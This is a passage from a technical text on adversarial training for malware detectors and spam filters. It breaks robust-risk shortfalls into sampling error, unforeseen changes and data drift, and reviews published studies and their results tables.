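$$\begin{aligned}R(h;D_1,U_1)-\hat R(h;U_0)=\ &\big[R(h;D_0,U_0)-\hat R(h;U_0)\big]\\+\ &\big[R(h;D_0,U_1)-R(h;D_0,U_0)\big]\\+\ &\big[R(h;D_1,U_1)-R(h;D_0,U_1)\big].\end{aligned}$$

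The first bracket is the robust generalization gap, which comes from having too few samples. The second is the added loss from changes that the training game left out, and the third is the added loss from drift in the data over time. More training data from $D_0$ can shrink only the first. The transfer lemma also covers only the first, because it compares two games in which the players have the same strategies.

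In the threshold example, a learner who picked the midpoint, $t=3.5$, made no errors on the sample and missed one twelfth of fresh malware under evasion. Suppose evaders then learn to lower scores by 2 instead of 1. Now the quarter of malware with scores below 5.5 escapes. If the scores of new malware also drift down, from between 4 and 10 to between 3 and 9, five twelfths escape. One of those twelfths is due to the small sample, two to the stronger evasion and two to the drift. A learner with unlimited data from the original distribution would have picked $t=3$ and still missed a third of the malware after both changes.

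For malware, the perturbation set depends on what a program can gain or lose while still working. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended adversarial training from images to programs described by yes-or-no features. The evader may add features but not remove them, so a program that lacks 100 features has $2^{100}$ permitted versions, about $10^{30}$. Training alters only the malware, because people who write harmless software have no reason to disguise it. Even a detector that solves this game perfectly may still fail against an evader who finds a way to hide a feature.

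Each bracket assumes an evader who always finds the best permitted alteration, but simulated evaders often miss it. A weak search during training makes the detector look safer on the sample than it is, and a weak search during testing makes the shortfall look too small. Studies of malware detectors therefore have to distinguish attacks that use new alterations from attacks that search the old ones better.

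### A contest with unknown attacks

In 2019 MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a malware classification challenge with AICS, a workshop on artificial intelligence for cyber security. The organizers gave each team 12,536 labelled training files and 3,133 unlabelled test files. They had altered some of the test files, but didn't tell the teams which ones or how. The features recorded which sequences of system calls a program made when it ran, with code numbers in place of the calls' names. All the files were malware, and the teams had to sort them into five types, such as worms and adware, so the challenge tested whether altered malware could pass as another type, not whether it could pass as harmless.

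The ranking used the macro F1 score. A type's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of files labeled as that type that belong to it, and the share of the type's files that get the label. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. This mattered because the largest type had 17 times as many training files as the smallest.

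The winners, Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, describe an ensemble of ten neural networks with a macro F1 of 88.3% on unaltered files and 63.0% on altered ones. They couldn't tell which changes would leave a program working, so they trained against small changes to any feature. After the organizers released the labels, they compared simpler models with a new ensemble of five networks:

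| Model | Macro F1, unaltered files | Macro F1, altered files | Accuracy, altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.9% | 35.0% | 63.5% |
| Features reduced to 0 or 1 | 88.0% | 35.5% | 63.8% |
| Adversarial training with small changes | 88.0% | 58.9% | 72.0% |
| Both | 87.9% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Ensemble of five networks with both | 88.6% | 63.0% | 76.0% |

Training against the wrong changes still raised macro F1 on altered files by 24 points. Reducing features to 0 or 1 had almost no effect by itself, unlike the thresholds that made MNIST easier to learn robustly. Varying the simulated attacks by starting the evader's search from randomly altered copies of each file raised a single network's macro F1 from 49.9% to 56.2%. Li, Li and colleagues measured these effects on the released test labels, so the best settings may look slightly better than they are.

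Drift probably contributed little to the ensemble's fall from 88.6% to 63.0%. An ordinary network scored 85.5% in cross-validation on the training files and 88.9% on the unaltered test files, so the test files were no harder before they were altered. The fall therefore comes from evasion, but the challenge doesn't show how much of it a larger training sample would have prevented.

The loss curves have the same ambiguity. For a network trained against small changes, the loss on altered test files rose markedly after about 10 epochs, while the loss on unaltered test files hardly changed until about epoch 100. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the network memorized the simulated changes. This resembles robust overfitting on images, but in the image experiments the attack was the same in training and testing. Here the network may have memorized individual training files, or it may have adapted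 to a kind of change that the organizers did not use. More data would help only in the first case. Measuring the loss on test files under the team's own simulated attack would help to tell the two cases apart, because that loss should rise only in the first.

The rise also did not cancel the benefit of adversarial training. The networks in the table trained for 30 epochs, well past the point where the loss began to rise. A team would have needed labelled examples of the organizers' attacks to avoid the rise through early stopping.

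### When the learner knows the evader's changes

The same researchers tested their methods on Drebin, a collection of Android apps, where they could choose what the learner knew. After cleaning, the collection contained 5,615 malicious and 42,333 harmless apps, which they split at random into training, validation and test sets. They altered 800 malicious test apps using nine attacks that had full knowledge of the detector. Averaged over the nine attacks, a network trained against the changes the evader could actually make detected 81.4% of the altered apps, compared with 57.6% for a network trained against small changes of any kind.

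Because the apps, the network size and the test attacks are the same, most of this 24-point difference must come from the changes used in training. The second network also trained on altered harmless apps, which may explain part of the difference. Results for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. Against three attacks that each make a few well-chosen changes, the first network detected 61% to 70% of the apps and the second only 17% to 22%.

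Li, Li and colleagues emphasize the gap between their ensemble's 98.5% accuracy on Drebin, against evaders with partial knowledge of the detector, and its 76.0% accuracy on the altered files in the challenge. They take this gap as evidence of how much it helps to know the attack. But the two tasks also differ in their number of classes (two versus five), programs and features, so the comparison within Drebin is better evidence.

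Even on Drebin, some of the simulated attacks that the detector had to withstand would have been useless to a real attacker, because the altered apps no longer worked. When the researchers ran ten malicious apps before and after alteration, eight of the originals worked, but only five of the altered versions did.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) uses one list of realistic changes in both training and testing. Its method, AutoRobust, protects a model that is part of a widely known commercial antivirus. The model reads a report of what a program did during a 150-second run in an isolated environment, such as the files it opened and the commands it executed. The evader may add entries to the report and replace most kinds of entry, but may not remove any. Removing an entry would require rewriting the program's source code, and the paper considers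 only evaders who modify the finished program.

The simulated evader learns by trial and error. In each of 15 rounds, it alters reports until the model accepts them or it runs out of changes, and the model then trains on the original and altered reports together. Rerunning every altered program would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment, so they edited the reports directly, which took about 45 hours. For the final test, they trained a new evader from scratch and attacked programs that the model had not seen:

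| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, with gradient-based changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The paper's text gives the final attack success as zero throughout, but its results show a rate above zero at the larger limit. For a version of the model that also identifies the malware family, attack success fell from 100% to 0.0% at the smaller limit and from 99.8% to 0.5% at the larger one. Both limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries.

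Only the first part of the shortfall remains when training and testing use the same changes and programs from the same collection. It was close to zero, whereas the gaps on CIFAR-10 were wide. The task was probably much easier than CIFAR-10. The malware came from only three families, which the researchers chose because they show their behaviour without an internet connection. The model could also rely on entries for certain system functions, which the evader can add but not replace, and these entries became more important to its decisions as training went on. One strong feature that the evader cannot cancel also made robust learning easy in Dan and colleagues' Gaussian problem.

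The second row compares training on gradient-based changes with training on realistic ones. Gradient-based changes often correspond to reports that no working program produces, and training on them barely reduced attack success. Training on realistic changes, with the same programs and the same test evader, reduced attack success by about 70 points more.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model withstands a given set of changes with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible evader succeeds with probability $1-p$. The theorem gives no guarantee for a particular trained model, because nobody knows whether the trained evader is the best possible. As with PGD on images, the measured success rate is a lower bound on the best possible evader's success rate.

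### A better attacker with the same changes

Whether hardening a detector against one attacker protects it from another depends on how thoroughly the training attacker searches the possible alterations. Al-Dujaili and colleagues found that a detector trained with partly random alterations also withstood an attack from outside their training method. That attack, like theirs, only added features.

A much larger study, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, compares two training attackers on Android malware. Both have the same stock of changes, which consist of inserting pieces of code from harmless apps. One attacker is greedy and always picks the change that seems to help most against the current detector. The other, REPLICANT, learns a general strategy for choosing changes from many attempts on many apps. The researchers hardened seven kinds of detector over 15 rounds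 against one attacker or the other. They then let both attack with full access to the detector, on malware from the two years after training. The figures are averages over the seven detectors:

| Attacker used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attacker | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT gave much better protection, even against the greedy attacker. McFadden and colleagues say this is because REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns, and the detector trains on all the successful ones. The greedy attacker, by contrast, follows a narrow path through the possible combinations.

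Individual detectors varied widely around these averages. A standard linear detector hardened against the greedy attacker still lost almost every contest with either attacker. A small neural network hardened in the same way lost only 12% of its contests with REPLICANT and 14% with the greedy attacker. Another detector lost 18.2% of its contests with REPLICANT but 51.2% with the greedy attacker, so a detector that does fairly well against a stronger attacker can still do badly against a weaker one.

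Both attackers chose from the same set of changes, so none of this is due to new changes. A detector with a low population robust risk for these changes would withstand both attackers. The greedy attacker played poorly in training, so the learner had not come close to solving even the sample game. Training against a weak single-step attack has a similar effect on images.

Attacks can also transfer from one detector to another. McFadden and colleagues trained REPLICANT on a substitute detector and used it against a target that returned only a verdict of harmful or benign. Across 1,764 pairs of substitute and target, it got 78.8% of the malware past the target within 20 attempts. Reusing the altered apps that had fooled the substitute worked for only 43.3%. A detector's owner who tests with a fixed collection of altered apps will therefore underestimate an attacker who can adapt.

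### Changes that the training game left out

To isolate the effect of new changes, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with only half of the stock of changes. Limited to the same half, REPLICANT succeeded against 8.7% of the malware. The researchers then gave it the other half in steps of a tenth of the total stock, without retraining the detectors, and its success rate rose to 91.3%. For detectors hardened against the greedy attacker, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

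The detectors and the test malware did not change between these measurements, so nearly all of the 83-point increase comes from the second part of the shortfall. The result is also a reason for caution about low attack success in other studies, because a detector can do well against every combination of known changes and still fail almost completely when the evader gets more changes of the same general kind. The learner could train on more changes, but only if it already knew about them.

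Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, looked at two kinds of attack that differ much more. Their Windows malware detector converts each file to an image and classifies the image with a neural network. One attack is PGD on the pixels of this image. The other rewrites parts of the program without changing what it does, and sees only the detector's score. Attack success, averaged over five test months and three false-alarm rates, was as follows:

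| Training | Slight pixel changes (up to 2/255) | Larger pixel changes (up to 8/255) | Program rewriting | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Against pixel changes up to 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Against pixel changes up to 8/255 | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Against program rewriting | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

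Protection against either family of attack did not extend to the other. Even within one family, training against slight pixel changes left the detector vulnerable to larger ones. A learner can protect against the larger changes in advance, but here doing so lowered detection of unaltered malware by 13 points.

The pixel attack beat detectors trained against program rewriting in every test, but few of these pixel changes would correspond to a working program, so the result matters little for real evasion. Whether training on pixel changes helps against rewriting matters more in practice, but the evidence on this is less precise. To compare all the detectors fairly, Li, Akil and Bertino attacked only malware that every detector caught before alteration, which left between 54 and 541 files for each combination of month and false-alarm rate. With 54 files, a success rate of 13% has a standard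 error of nearly 5 points, and the rates varied by 7 to 14 points between months, so a benefit of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The low success rate of program rewriting against the unhardened detector is also weak evidence about rewriting in general, because the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against another published detector that reads raw bytes. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that a network trained first on photographs is not very sensitive to small local differences in the image of a file.

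### Later months and years

Drift can worsen a detector's performance more than hardening does. In McFadden and colleagues' data, unhardened detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year, without any simulated evasion. They missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. These figures depend partly on what counts as malware. The researchers labeled an app as malware if at least two antivirus programs flagged it. When they required four, the miss rates were all lower, at 15.6% for 2021, 46.9% for 2022 and 66.2% for 2023, but drift was still large.

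Evasion also became easier as the data aged. REPLICANT's success against unhardened detectors, with 20 attempts, was 70.0% on malware from the year of training, 78.7% one year later, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. The test included only malware that every detector caught before alteration, so the increase comes on top of the growing number of files that escape without any help. Drift apparently brings even the detected malware closer to the boundary. (The last figure covers only detectors trained on 2021 data.)

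The usual response to drift is to keep training. In the next experiment, McFadden and colleagues updated detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector's predictions for them were uncertain. They measured the F1 score for detecting malware over three years of later data and the success of two attackers, one with full access to the detector and one that saw only its predicted labels.

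| Detector | F1 score over time | Success with full access | Success with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hardened nor updated | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates that include altered malware | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates repaired much of the damage from drift but gradually weakened the protection against evasion, because each update moved the detector towards one that works well when nobody is trying to evade it. Adding altered versions of each month's malware to the updates prevented this and barely lowered the F1 score. The scores are still low in absolute terms. In the first month after training, F1 averaged 80.4% for the unhardened detectors and 74.8% for those hardened against REPLICANT.

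The attack success rates in this table understate the risk to a detector's owner, because the attackers stopped learning when the original training period ended. The table shows that a hardened detector can withstand old attackers for years. But in the earlier test on malware from the two following years, new attackers that could learn against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the old attackers. The tests differ in other ways too, but most of the gap is probably due to the new attackers' ability to adapt.

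Li, Akil and Bertino's detector is designed to handle drift. Each month it trains on the same malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 recent files, and it must use features that look alike in the old and new data. The test uses files from the following month. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

The benefit of adding altered versions of the older malware to the training data depended on the attack. Against slight pixel changes, adding them reduced attack success from 28.6% to 3.2%. Against program rewriting, it reduced attack success only from 5.1% to 3.2%, and detection of unaltered malware fell from 70.0% to 31.3%. The researchers think successful rewriting is specific to each program, so altered old files resemble neither the clean nor the altered files of later months. Responding to drift by adding more old attacks can therefore make the detector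 worse.

### How to measure the parts separately

An experiment could separate the effects of too few samples, new changes and drift by testing one hardened detector against both known and new changes, on fresh data from the training period and on later data. In each of these four tests, a new attacker would have to learn against that detector, because a poor search could hide a weakness. Comparing results for known changes on the training data and on fresh data from the same period would show the effect of too few samples. The other comparisons would show the separate effects of new changes and drift and, since the two can reinforce each other, how far their combined effect exceeds the sum.

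None of the malware studies covers all four cases. The Drebin experiment compares known and unexpected changes without later data, and AutoRobust covers only known changes. McFadden and colleagues compare known and new changes, but they test their hardened detectors on later malware, so the 9.9% and 8.7% figures include some effect of drift. Li, Akil and Bertino always test on the following month's data. The studies therefore provide stronger evidence that new changes greatly reduce detectors' performance than they do for any estimate of the loss from too few samples.

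The definition of attack success makes this worse. Most of these studies attack only malware that the detector caught before alteration, and some require that every detector in the comparison caught it. This isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out files that escape unaltered. Suppose a detector catches 40% of later malware, and an attacker alters those files so that a tenth of them escape. Attack success is 10%, but a robust risk would count all the malware that escapes, which is 64%.

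With real evaders, the second and third parts may also be impossible to tell apart. McFadden and colleagues point out that malware authors keep changing their programs partly to avoid detection. Some of the apparent drift in a collection of later malware is therefore evasion of earlier detectors, but the collection does not record which changes were made for that purpose.

### Spam senders with aims of their own

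Spam filters can also prepare for future evaders by predicting what they will want to do. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) and a 2012 paper by Brückner and colleagues model the filter and the senders as two players who move at the same time and whose objectives need not be opposed. A sender may, for example, prefer a message that still persuades its readers to one that passes the filter more reliably. The filter trains against the messages such a sender would choose, rather than the worst message in a perturbation set.

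This can go badly wrong if the game has more than one equilibrium, as a small example shows. Suppose a newsletter sender and a filter both gain if they settle on the same message format. The filter picks a number $w$ between −1 and 1, where the two ends stand for two formats, and the sender picks $a$ from the same range. Their costs are

$$\tfrac\rho2w^2-wa\quad\text{for the filter},\qquad \tfrac\rho2a^2-wa\quad\text{for the sender},$$

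where $\rho$ is a penalty for extreme choices. The filter's best response is $w=a/\rho$ and the sender's is $a=w/\rho$, or the nearest end of the range if these values lie outside it. If $\rho$ is greater than 1, each response is smaller than the choice it answers, so the only equilibrium is $w=a=0$. If $\rho=\tfrac12$, then $w=a=1$ and $w=a=-1$ are equilibria too. A filter that plays 1 has a cost of −0.75 if the sender also plays 1, but 1.25 if the sender plays −1. Both have then followed an equilibrium strategy, and both do badly.

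Brückner and colleagues identify conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium in their prediction game and derive algorithms that find it. They apply these to two standard linear classifiers, producing Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine, and study both on email. A unique equilibrium removes the problem of coordination, but the filter still computes it from a finite set of messages, so sampling error remains, and it still needs correct assumptions about the senders' costs. Even a tiny error in those assumptions can change the filter's best choice, as in the earlier example of rewritten text and images.

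Mail archives have an advantage over simulated attacks because they contain real spam. A filter trained on earlier mail and tested on later mail faces changes that spammers actually made. But those spammers were responding to the filters in use at the time, not the one under test. If a Nash filter beats an ordinary one on such an archive, it has anticipated the general direction in which spam was changing, but spammers who faced it directly might have changed their messages in other ways. To observe their response, a mail provider would have to use the new filter on some accounts and the old one on others, and record how the incoming messages changed. Even this could miss part of the response, since a spammer who sends the same campaign to both groups must use one template against both filters.
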